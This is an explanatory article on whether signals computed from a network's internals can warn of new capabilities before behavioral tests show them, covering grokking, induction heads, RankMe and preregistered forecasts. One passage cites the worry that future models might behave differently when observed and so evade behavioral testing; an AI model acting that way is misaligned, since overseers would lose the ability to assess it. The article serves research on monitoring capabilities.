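# Retrospective and prospective tests of internal signals of AI capability

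## Internal signals of capability and the ways to test them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of values, called weights, that training adjusts. An internal signal of capability is a quantity that researchers compute from those weights, or from the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing an input, rather than from its final output. In several networks, most of them small, such quantities changed before the network gained a new ability. If the same held for the largest models, a developer might learn that a model was developing the ability to find exploitable flaws in software while it still failed every test of that skill. Confidence in these signals depends on how researchers tested them, which was mostly after training ended, on models whose abilities they already knew.

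### Training, checkpoints and probes

A language model's weights start out as random numbers. At each training step, the model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The loss measures the remaining error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a lot of text, so a lower loss means better prediction. The model learns facts by predicting text, without a programmer entering them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example that apples grow on trees. Developers find out which facts a model has learned by testing it.

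During training, developers save copies of the model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints. A researcher can load any checkpoint and test it as if training had stopped there. A behavioral evaluation scores the model's outputs on a set of tasks, and running the same evaluation on every checkpoint produces a curve of scores. The emergence event is the first checkpoint at which this curve passes a stated threshold and stays above it.

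Internal signals come from the same checkpoints but are measured inside the network. As text passes through the network, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A final set of weights, the readout, converts the last of these lists, the final hidden state, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher fits to the activations to see whether it can recover some fact about the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many directions, called features, without the researcher having to choose a fact to look for. These features often match recognizable concepts.

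He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give an unusually clear example of a model containing information before its output shows it. They fed the words "The keys to the cabinet" to an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B, an open model with public checkpoints. The next word should be "are", but the checkpoint scored "is" higher. When the researchers passed the same hidden state through the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. Linear probes could also decode whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it.

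They also trained small models from scratch and found that raising the learning rate of the readout alone made the gap close sooner, with little effect on the final loss. The amount of warning therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and a figure measured under one recipe may not apply under another.

### Sudden abilities under a smooth loss

The loss averages over a very large number of different prediction problems and usually falls smoothly, but individual abilities may improve abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes a proposed explanation in which models learn discrete units of ability, each perhaps abruptly, but the units come up at different frequencies in the data, so their combined effect on the loss is smooth. An ability that mattered for only one token in a million could develop quickly without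 visibly changing the loss curve.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the best-known definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. This definition compares finished models of different sizes, whereas a warning during training has to work within a single run, from one checkpoint to the next. Evidence about differences between models does not automatically apply to changes within a run. The standard examples of jumps within a single run are grokking, in which a small network generalizes long after it has memorized its training examples, and the formation of induction heads, attention components that continue a repeated sequence.

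### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that it equals (N/c)^α for some constant c and a negative α. The probability p of getting a single token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which climbs smoothly. Now mark an answer of L tokens as correct only if every token is correct. If errors are independent, accuracy is about p^L. Count wrong tokens instead, and the expected number is about L(1 − p), a straight line in p. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the two scores look like this:

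| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Small test sets make the problem worse. On a 100-question test, a model in the top row would score zero nearly four times out of five and appear unable to add at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors within an answer are not independent, but their approximation fit the data well. They took outputs from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, where earlier work had reported sudden jumps in performance. The jumps appeared when they scored answers by exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly with model size when they counted the token edits needed to fix each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact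 match. They then checked a hand-annotated list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of them appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

The same arithmetic applies to training time as to model size, which complicates tests of internal signals. In the five-digit example, exact match passes 50% when per-digit accuracy passes 87%. A plot of per-digit accuracy would have shown it rising through 50%, 60% and 70% before then. If an internal signal rises over the same stretch of training, and the researcher compares it only with exact match, the researcher will credit the signal with a warning that a smoother behavioral score would have given with almost no extra work.

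The scoring argument does not explain every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the more relevant reply here because it looks at intermediate checkpoints. On two multiple-choice exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, it replaced accuracy with the Brier score, a continuous measure of the error in the model's probabilities. The score stayed no better than random guessing until the training loss fell to a certain level, and then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) covers small models trained on addition with different random seeds, whose results still fell into two clusters under a continuous error measure.

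The critics' smooth metrics also have a hindsight problem, since CSET points out that researchers devised them only after seeing the jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, makes the same complaint and adds that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about, because a program that is nearly right may still not run. Both points are fair, but they apply equally to internal signals. Choosing either kind of early indicator after the jump proves little about whether anyone could have chosen it before.

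### What researchers hoped for

The hope that a model's internals would give advance notice of its capabilities appears early in the AI safety literature. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda, includes "emergent hazardous capabilities" in its section on monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues were worried because GPT-3 had gained arithmetic as it grew, without explicit training in it, and users of an image model had found after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. They also thought that some future models might behave differently when observed, so behavioral tests alone could miss hazards.

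Researchers in 2021 asked for tools to inspect models and foresee unexpected jumps in capability. They suggested that large research groups scan models for capabilities nobody had yet observed. They also proposed trying to predict what a model can do from its weights alone, which might reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. To test whether a detector is sensitive enough, researchers could implant a hidden function in a model and see whether the detector finds it. A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed "transparency tools" for this purpose, in the hope that they could be used to find emergent capabilities both before and after the fact.

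Some of these requests involve detecting an ability from a finished model's weights, while others involve forecasting a jump in ability, and they are not all equally hard. Implanting a function in a model tests whether a detector can find something already present, but not whether an alarm at one checkpoint predicts an ability at a later one.

In January 2025, forecasting capabilities from internal signals was still largely undone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting the capabilities that arise during training or finetuning among the open problems of its field, which studies the mechanisms inside neural networks. Most of the field's methods break a trained network into parts and describe what the parts do. Sharkey and colleagues argue that prediction also requires describing how those mechanisms change throughout learning,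 and they want to link the appearance of capabilities to properties of the training data. Another gap concerns abilities that a model does not show but that better prompting or some finetuning would bring out. These abilities make it hard to say when a capability appeared, because a checkpoint that fails an evaluation with one prompt can pass it with a better one.

### One invented signal, tested three ways

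Suppose a lab wants to be warned before a model becomes able to add four-digit numbers. (This example is made up.) The event to predict is exact-match accuracy passing 50% and staying there. The candidate signal is a "carry score", which measures how accurately a probe on one layer's activations can identify whether the tens column of the sum produces a carry.

A researcher at the lab begins with a finished run of 100 checkpoints, in which the event came at checkpoint 60. She analyzes the final model, finds that information about carrying is clearest in layer 12, fits a probe there and runs it on the saved checkpoints. The carry score passes 80% at checkpoint 45. If 80% is the threshold, that crossing is the alarm, and the lead time is 15 checkpoints. This is a retrospective test, because she chose the signal after she knew the outcome. It can show that something inside this network changed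 before the behavior did. But with 24 layers, four columns and five plausible thresholds, she had 480 possible alarms to choose from.

Next she writes down a rule: layer 12, tens column, alarm at 80%, event due 15 checkpoints later. She applies it to nine other runs that have already finished, which makes this a backtest. If six of the nine events land within five checkpoints of the prediction, that is better evidence, because the rule could have failed. If some of the runs never learn to add, she can also count false alarms, where the alarm goes off but the ability never appears. The surest way to get such cases is a blocked run, which the lab designs so that the ability cannot form, for instance by removing every sum from the training data. However, she can already see the outcomes in a backtest, so she could drop a failed run because its data looked odd, or try layer 13 and report that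 instead, without readers knowing.

Before the eleventh run starts, the researcher fixes the rule, the event and the scoring method in a dated record that nobody can alter afterwards. This record, called a preregistration, makes the test prospective. The alarm comes at checkpoint 38, so the rule predicts that the model will learn to add at checkpoint 53, give or take five. The model learns to add at checkpoint 71, so the forecast has publicly failed.

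| What the researcher can choose | Retrospective test | Backtest | Prospective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Anything, with the outcome in view | One written rule, though she can quietly revise it | Nothing after registration |
| Threshold | Whichever gives a good lead | Same as for the signal | Nothing after registration |
| Event | Any cutoff on any score | Repairs where a curve behaves oddly | Nothing, even if the definition was poor |
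| Runs to report | Often just the run that suggested the signal | Any selection of finished runs | Which runs to register, but not which registered runs to count |

The event row causes real problems. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) defined the event in advance as half of each run's own maximum score. A late outlier in one public set of checkpoints broke that definition, so Howe replaced it with an absolute threshold and reported the change. Without a dated record of the original definition, readers would have had no way to detect the same change.

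Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before behavioral ones is retrospective.

### Earlier, when, and better than what

Papers on internal signals often fail to distinguish three claims: that a signal changes before behavior does, that it predicts when the capability will appear, and that it does so better than a measure that is easier to obtain.

That a signal changes before the ability appears is the easiest property to show and the least useful on its own. The lead time depends on the thresholds the researcher sets for the signal and the ability. Lowering the carry score threshold from 80% to 60% lengthens the lead time, although the model hasn't changed. A quantity that rises from the first step of every run will precede any ability, but it will also rise in runs where the ability never appears, so researchers need to report false alarms alongside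 lead times.

A signal that predicts when a capability will appear has to change earlier in runs where the capability appears earlier. Howe trained 30 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with identical settings but different random seeds, and timed when each began to continue repeated sequences. The behavioral score rose slowly before it jumped, but the timing of the slow rise had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the timing of the jump (1 would mean the same order across all runs, 0 no relation). The timing of an internal signal, the formation of an attention component that induction heads rely on, had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the timing of the jump, and the signal came a median of 975 training steps earlier.

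To be useful, the internal signal has to beat a baseline, which is a simpler forecast. Howe's baseline was an alarm on the training loss, with its threshold picked in hindsight to give it the best chance. The alarm ordered the runs exactly as well as the internal signal, with a correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps, so it was mostly detecting the jump as it happened. The internal signal's only advantage was its lead time, and a report that left out either the correlation or the lead time would have misled readers.

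An easily obtained baseline sometimes predicts gains better than a signal computed from the model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines which individual problems a model gets better at during post-training, the training that follows initial training on text prediction. For each held-out run, it compared three predictors: the gains of a single existing checkpoint from another family of runs, the best signal computable from the base model, and a larger model's pass rate on the same problems. The existing checkpoint's correlation with the new run's gains was higher than the base-model signal's by 0.16 on one base model and 0.17 on another, and the checkpoint was the better predictor of the two for 17 of 18 held-out runs. A developer who has kept earlier runs already has this kind of baseline. For the invented carry score, the obvious baseline is per-digit accuracy, which requires marking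 the same answers a second way but no probe or access to activations.

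## Signals found by taking apart small models after training

The best-known internal signals come from networks that researchers took apart after training. In a very small network that learned to add, two measures changed for thousands of steps while test accuracy stayed flat. In language models with up to 13 billion parameters, an attention mechanism formed just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Both results come from retrospective tests. A further problem with the measures from the adding network is that, in their original form, they could not be computed until training was over.

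### Grokking in a network that adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113, in which 113 is subtracted from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each pass over the training pairs, called an epoch, was a single training step. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights that do little to reduce the loss shrink toward zero.

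The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, because it had memorized the answers. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when the network grokked and accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. To find out what the network had learned, the researchers examined its finished weights. They found that it treats numbers as positions on a circle:

1. The first set of weights turns each number *a* into the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1, the 113 numbers sit in order around the circle.
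2. The middle of the network combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs, using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). The result is the position of the sum on the circle.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the readout computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

One frequency is not enough, because wrong answers can score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Deleting any one of the five from the network's outputs raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

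Nanda and colleagues then turned these deletions into two measures for earlier checkpoints. For restricted loss, they computed the loss using only the parts of the outputs that vary with the sum at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. A low restricted loss means that the circular method already works, even if other parts of the network make the final answer wrong. For excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. A memorized solution is spread over many frequencies, so deleting five should barely raise its loss, but the loss should rise more in a network that relies on the circular method.

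| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Test accuracy stayed flat during circuit formation, which lasted 8,000 epochs, while the circular method gradually replaced the memorized answers inside the network. Accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

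Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. They repeated the experiment with four other random seeds. Memorization was over by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times. An alarm set to go off when excluded loss started to rise would therefore probably have gone off at about the same epoch in every run, without showing which network would generalize first. Networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularization did not grok at all, so they would be well suited to counting false alarms.

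### Induction heads in larger language models

An attention head is a model component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, a type of attention head called an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic followed these heads through training.

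The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before it. The second, the induction head, operates at the new "Mrs". It compares the current token with the information stored at earlier positions, gives most of its attention to the position that matches, and raises the probability of the token there. The second head depends on the output of the first, so an ordinary transformer with one layer cannot form the pair.

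To detect induction heads, the researchers gave each model a sequence of random tokens, then repeated it. They used random tokens so that familiar phrases wouldn't help the model. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token right after the previous occurrence of the current token. To measure behavior, the researchers used the difference between the model's loss on the 500th token of a text and its loss on the 50th. A bigger gap means the model benefits more from earlier text, an ability known as in-context learning.

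They applied these measures to 34 models, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers, and a larger series ran from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). This generally happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. For the large models, this was only 1–2% of the way through training.

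The change also appeared in individual predictions. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues then changed when the mechanism could form. In attention, each position has a vector called a key, which helps determine how much attention later positions give it. The researchers replaced the key at position *j* with a blend of that key and the previous position's, σ(α)*k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α))*k*ⱼ₋₁, where training sets α and σ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. The blend could add information about the previous token to a position's key, doing the job of the first head within a single layer. One-layer models, which otherwise gained very little in-context learning, acquired it, and two-layer models acquired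 it earlier than usual. Few internal signals have evidence this strong that the mechanism affects when the ability appears, though this evidence comes only from very small models. Removing individual heads from small models also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers had no such results for the larger series.

The prefix-matching score worked much less well as a warning. Induction heads formed in the same window as the ability, so the score gave no clear lead time. Any lead would have been hard to see in the larger series anyway, because the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints per model, at doubling intervals. For the four smaller models in that series, the relevant checkpoints were at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the window. The previous-token head is a better candidate for an early signal because the induction head depends on it. Both Howe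 and *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) later used the previous-token head to make forecasts.

### Why these measures were not forecasts

A researcher watching the modular addition run at epoch 5,000, thousands of epochs before the jump, would have needed the five key frequencies to compute restricted loss. Nanda and colleagues got those frequencies from the finished weights. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56, and she would not have known to choose five, because the networks with other seeds used three or four, and different ones each time. She would also have had to guess first that the network would do addition with sines and cosines.

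Restricted loss is circular as a forecast because it measures how well the final solution's components work at an earlier checkpoint. Nobody could have used it at epoch 5,000 to predict that the network would succeed. If a run ends with a working solution, restricted loss is bound to be low by the end, but it could have stayed high until the moment test loss dropped. It started falling well before then, which is good evidence that the network learned gradually.

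In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual procedure for progress measures, which are quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. Researchers typically derive these measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about the local learning coefficient, which describes the shape of the loss around a model's current weights.

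Prefix matching is less circular than restricted loss. Anyone can compute it at any checkpoint of any language model with accessible attention weights, without knowing how training will end. It still relies on hindsight, because the same group of researchers learned what to look for by discovering induction heads in two-layer models they took apart after training. But a researcher could register the prefix-matching score unchanged for a new run, which she could not do with the original version of restricted loss.

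### Reusing a measure on new runs

Defenders of these measures reasonably reply that researchers have to discover a signal before they can test it. Once they know what to look for, they can apply the same measure to training runs that have not finished. But this reply only works if the measure meets some demanding conditions.

The signal's definition must not depend on the end of the new run. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues give a simple fix in a footnote, which is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar to the originals. A researcher at epoch 5,000 could have computed this version if she already knew about the circular method from an earlier network. She would still have needed a threshold and a rule for predicting when the capability would appear once the signal crossed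 it.

The new network must also solve the problem in the same way as the old one. This held up well for modular addition, where networks with other seeds, depths and prime moduli learned variants of the same algorithm. It is less certain for induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2, an older language model, has a second way of building them. In this version, the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the induction head attends one position later. A detector that looked only for previous-token heads could miss an ability that formed this way. Barez and colleagues point out that even within one training run, the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm survives. An alarm tied to one head might then stop working without any change in what the model can do.

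Even if a measure meets both conditions, it may not change early enough to be useful. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tried restricted loss on a new task, deciding whether two whole numbers are both odd or both even. They knew the correct rule, so they could keep exactly the part of the outputs that followed it. In four runs that had grokked clearly, test loss stayed flat for thousands of epochs, and the adapted measure began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. The four runs came from a pool of 1,000. Only 177 of those finished with test accuracy of at least 95%, and the other 823 would have been useful for finding false alarms.

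Lin and Wang found that a network's response to changes in weight decay shifted about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. They raised or lowered weight decay in copies of the network for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later each copy generalized. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect on the timing. Later, larger increases brought generalization forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. But they could measure this only by training each altered copy until it generalized, and a single run in their study needed 3,310 copies. The signal therefore cannot serve as a warning, because it becomes available only after the copies have gained the ability.

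The results are hardest to extend from toy tasks to the training of large language models. Grokking experiments use different amounts of data, strengths of weight decay and numbers of passes over the same examples, and Barez and colleagues say that current studies have not shown that the quantitative results carry over. They describe some encouraging cases in language models. In one, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar benchmark improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was on a plateau, before performance rose quickly. These cases suggest that lead times are not limited to arithmetic puzzles, but researchers found these lead times in retrospect too.

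### Measures that need no finished solution

Deriving a measure from theory can avoid the circularity. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced progress measures this way, before the work on modular addition. The task was sparse parity, in which the input is a list of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of *k* of them. The network is not told which *k*. Finding only some of them does not lower the error, because the product of any wrong subset is uncorrelated with the answer. In most of the paper's networks, the error therefore stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply.

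Training makes progress before the error falls, although from the outside it looks like a blind search. A blind search would sometimes succeed early by chance, but Barak and colleagues saw no very early successes in a million trials. Their mathematical analysis shows how progress begins in a single neuron whose weights all start out equal. Averaged over all inputs, the first training update is slightly larger for the weights on inputs that matter than for the others. The difference shrinks as the list gets longer, in proportion to *n* to the power −(*k* − 1)/2, so with three relevant inputs it is proportional to 1/*n*. It is too small to affect the error at first, but training keeps amplifying it.

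The analysis suggested a simple measure, the greatest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value. It can be computed without knowing which inputs matter. It rose during the plateau and distinguished a network that was slowly learning the parity from one trained on noise, which is a basic check against false alarms. It is a much better starting point for a forecast than restricted loss, but its derivation relies on the exact structure of the parity task, so it does not show how to construct a similar measure for a skill such as programming. A related measure, the total distance that the weights had moved, did not help Lin and Wang on their odd-and-even task because it leveled off early in training, long before the network generalized.

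Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Progress Measures* that existing measures track grokking without explaining why they work. They propose a simpler measure for modular arithmetic: the average distance between the network's internal representations of consecutive numbers, such as 41 and 42. Computing it requires neither the key frequencies nor a test set. They report that its curve is nearly identical to the test loss curve, which they count as a success. This makes the measure useful for monitoring, but it gives no advance warning because it moves together with the test loss.

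In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for measures that don't require knowing the algorithm a network learns. They divided each network into its readout and everything before it, which they call the encoder. They grouped the final hidden states by correct answer and measured how well the groups separated. To find their main measure, the critical dimension, they projected the hidden states onto randomly chosen spaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which linear boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower value means the encoder has organized the inputs more cleanly.

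They tested this on modular addition, sparse parity and a task that involves combining reorderings of five items. In every combination of task and network, roughly 20% to 80% of the fall in critical dimension for training inputs, and 5% to 50% for test inputs, came before test accuracy rose sharply. So the encoder was already improving during the plateau, and the researchers could detect this using only the correct labels.

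Those percentages are shares of the total fall, which nobody knows until training ends, so a researcher partway through a run could not tell whether she had seen 5% of it or 50%. The percentages also vary too widely to suggest a threshold for the next run. Chou and colleagues present the measure as a way to diagnose how a network is learning, and they made no forecasts with it.

In one of Chou and colleagues' experiments, the critical dimension moved in the wrong direction. The network learned to recognize handwritten digits from a small set of images, starting from unusually large weights. Its test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the critical dimension had been rising beforehand. They concluded that the odd training setup had damaged the encoder and that this was not genuine grokking. This seems right, since the network ended at around 80% accuracy on a task where a much simpler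 method gets close to 98%. But test accuracy did rise, and an alarm set to trigger when the critical dimension fell would have given no warning of it.

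## Comparing many signals on saved checkpoints

Researchers who study one signal tend to pick one that already looks promising. A fairer approach is to compute several signals on the same saved checkpoints, for many abilities, and see which changed before behavior did. Billa (2026) did this in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, with five measures and 120 emergence events. In small models trained on simple tasks, the measure that took the least compute usually changed first. It was much worse at predicting which ability would emerge next, and in language models it did not consistently change first.

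### Eight tasks at five model sizes

Billa trained five transformers with between 405,000 and 85 million parameters. Each model learned eight tasks at the same time: copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing two numbers, working out whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic. Every task had three difficulty levels, giving 24 abilities per model and 120 events in total. Billa estimates that there are about 40 independent observations, because the levels of one task develop together and models of similar size learn in similar ways.

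The event was the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 10% and stayed above that level for at least five checkpoints. Billa chose this low threshold because random characters would almost never form a right answer. But the odd-or-even task has only two possible answers, so a model that had learned only to write one of them would be right about half the time. For this task and the comparison task, which has three possible answers, the event may only show when the model learned the answer format.

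These two tasks, along with copying and reversing, make up the easy group, which the models nearly always learned within 1,000 steps. Addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication make up the hard group. Apart from the easiest modular sums, these took thousands of steps, and the hardest multiplications took between 40,000 and 56,000.

### How RankMe works

The measure that did best, RankMe, estimates how many directions a model's activations make use of. To compute it for one task, Billa ran 200 examples through the model and put the final layer's activations in a table with one row per example. A standard decomposition splits this table into perpendicular directions and gives each one a size, called its singular value. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the singular values divided by their total, then

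RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Suppose the activations use only two directions, with singular values of 3 and 1. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the sum is 0.56, and RankMe is exp(0.56), or about 1.75. Two equal singular values would give exactly 2, and a single direction would give 1.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the name RankMe for a slightly different quantity. This version starts from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values if the activations average zero. The shares in the example would then be 0.9 and 0.1, and RankMe would be 1.38. Anyone who preregisters a RankMe threshold has to specify which version they are using.

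### Which measure changed first

| Measure | What it describes | Time per checkpoint | How often it changed before behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | How many directions the activations use | 1 second | 86% |
| Fisher effective rank | How much the weight updates from single examples differ | 85 seconds | About 62% |
| Gradient covariance rank | How much the weight updates from whole batches differ | 15 seconds | About 50% |
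| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | How sharply the loss curves around the current weights | 30 seconds | 17% |
| Local learning coefficient | How complex the loss is near the current weights | 11 seconds | 0% (0 of 24) |

Billa reports these rates for the smallest model, but the paper's compute budget lists the Hessian and gradient covariance work only under the Pythia language models, so the five rates may not all come from the same networks.

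RankMe fell sharply for every task during the first 200 steps, then recovered. In the smallest model, it changed before behavior did in 86% of cases, with a median lead of about 700 steps. The rate was 87.5% in the 1.8M-parameter model, 37.5% at 7.4M, and 25% at 25M. Billa attributes the lower rates in the larger models to the easy tasks. The 25M model learned all of them between steps 200 and 400, right after the initial collapse, and the checkpoints were 100 steps apart, which left almost no time for RankMe to change first.

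For hard tasks alone, the rate was 100% in the two smallest models and 75% in the next two. With only four hard tasks, that is 14 cases out of 16. Billa gives no rate for the 85M model. The figures for the 25M model are inconsistent, because 25% of all eight tasks is two, but 75% of the four hard tasks is three. The reported 86% is also impossible with eight tasks. Billa may have counted over different sets of tasks, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

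The size of the initial collapse differed by task. For modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to a low of about 2.1 in models of every size, while for sorting the low averaged 6.2 and rose with model size. Billa suggests that modular arithmetic needs only two dimensions because its answers fit on a circle, as Nanda and colleagues found. This explanation is doubtful because RankMe reached its low thousands of steps before the models could do the harder modular sums.

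### A lag between two finished curves

To test whether a measure changed before the behavioral score did, Billa computed how much each changed from one checkpoint to the next. Billa then shifted one series of changes against the other by up to 20 checkpoints in either direction and found the shift with the strongest correlation. The measure counted as leading if its changes came earlier at that shift and the correlation was above 0.3 or below -0.3.

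This calculation needs the whole run. The smallest model learned the hardest modular sums at step 16,000. At step 8,000, a forecaster would have had half of the RankMe curve and an accuracy curve that had barely moved. She couldn't have found the best shift, because it depends mostly on the jump in accuracy she was trying to predict.

She also wouldn't have known whether to look for a rise or a fall in RankMe. Both positive and negative correlations count, so a rise could come before one ability and a fall before another. And a lag measured in checkpoints doesn't convert to a fixed amount of training, because Billa saved checkpoints less often later in a run. Seven checkpoints covered 700 steps at the start but 3,500 steps after step 10,000.

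Billa's experiment cannot provide a false-alarm rate for any of the measures either, because every model eventually learned all 24 abilities. Billa tested 13 measures as detectors of coming events, and across all model sizes, none preceded the behavior in more than 69% of cases.

### Predicting which ability comes next

Billa also ran a test that is much closer to a real forecast. RankMe reaches its low point within the first few hundred steps, so a developer could use it to predict the order in which a model will learn the remaining abilities. The rank correlation between the low points and the order of emergence ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, depending on model size.

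Most of that came from telling easy tasks from hard ones. Billa checked how often RankMe put pairs of tasks in the right order, where chance would be 50%. It was right for 88% of pairs with one easy and one hard task, but people can guess without looking inside a network that multiplication takes longer to learn than copying. Within the hard group it was right for 78% of pairs, largely because sorting tended to come early and multiplication late.

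Within the easy group, RankMe was right only 27% of the time. This may be weaker evidence against RankMe than it seems, because the easy tasks often tied. At medium difficulty, the 85M model learned all four at step 200, so there was no order to predict.

The result was worse for reversals, where a larger model learns two tasks in the opposite order from a smaller one. At medium difficulty, the smallest model learned addition at step 6,000 and modular arithmetic at step 8,000, while the next size up learned modular arithmetic at step 6,000 and addition at step 8,500. A developer who relied on the smaller model would have expected the wrong order, so an internal signal could be useful here. RankMe predicted the direction of such reversals only 26% of the time. Billa accordingly presents the work as a description of how abilities emerge and says that it is not a prediction tool.

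### The same measure in language models

Billa then computed RankMe on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using seven sets of prompts that covered abilities such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall. RankMe again collapsed early, falling by 50–75% within about 128 steps, but its lead over behavior did not reappear. In the 160M model, RankMe changed after behavior, and in the 410M model the results were mixed. For the 2.8B model, Billa chose 17 checkpoints around step 65,000, where the model's arithmetic was known to improve abruptly, and found no distinctive change in RankMe.

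Billa attributes the failure to a difference in training data. The small models trained on the same tasks that the measure used, while Pythia trained on a broad mixture of text that didn't include the prompts. The prompt sets were also small, some with only 16 examples. Either the mismatch or the small prompt sets could explain the failure, but a developer monitoring a large language model would face the same mismatch, so the Pythia result matters more for frontier training than the 86% result.

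Li and colleagues had already followed RankMe through the training of Pythia and OLMo-2, another family of open models. After the initial collapse, RankMe rose to two or three times its previous level, then fell again. During the rise, the models' predictions came to match short phrases in the training data more closely. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mainly during the later fall. A developer could not reliably use the start of that fall as an alarm, because RankMe rose and fell again late in the training of the 7B OLMo-2 model, and she could not have been sure at the time which fall had begun.

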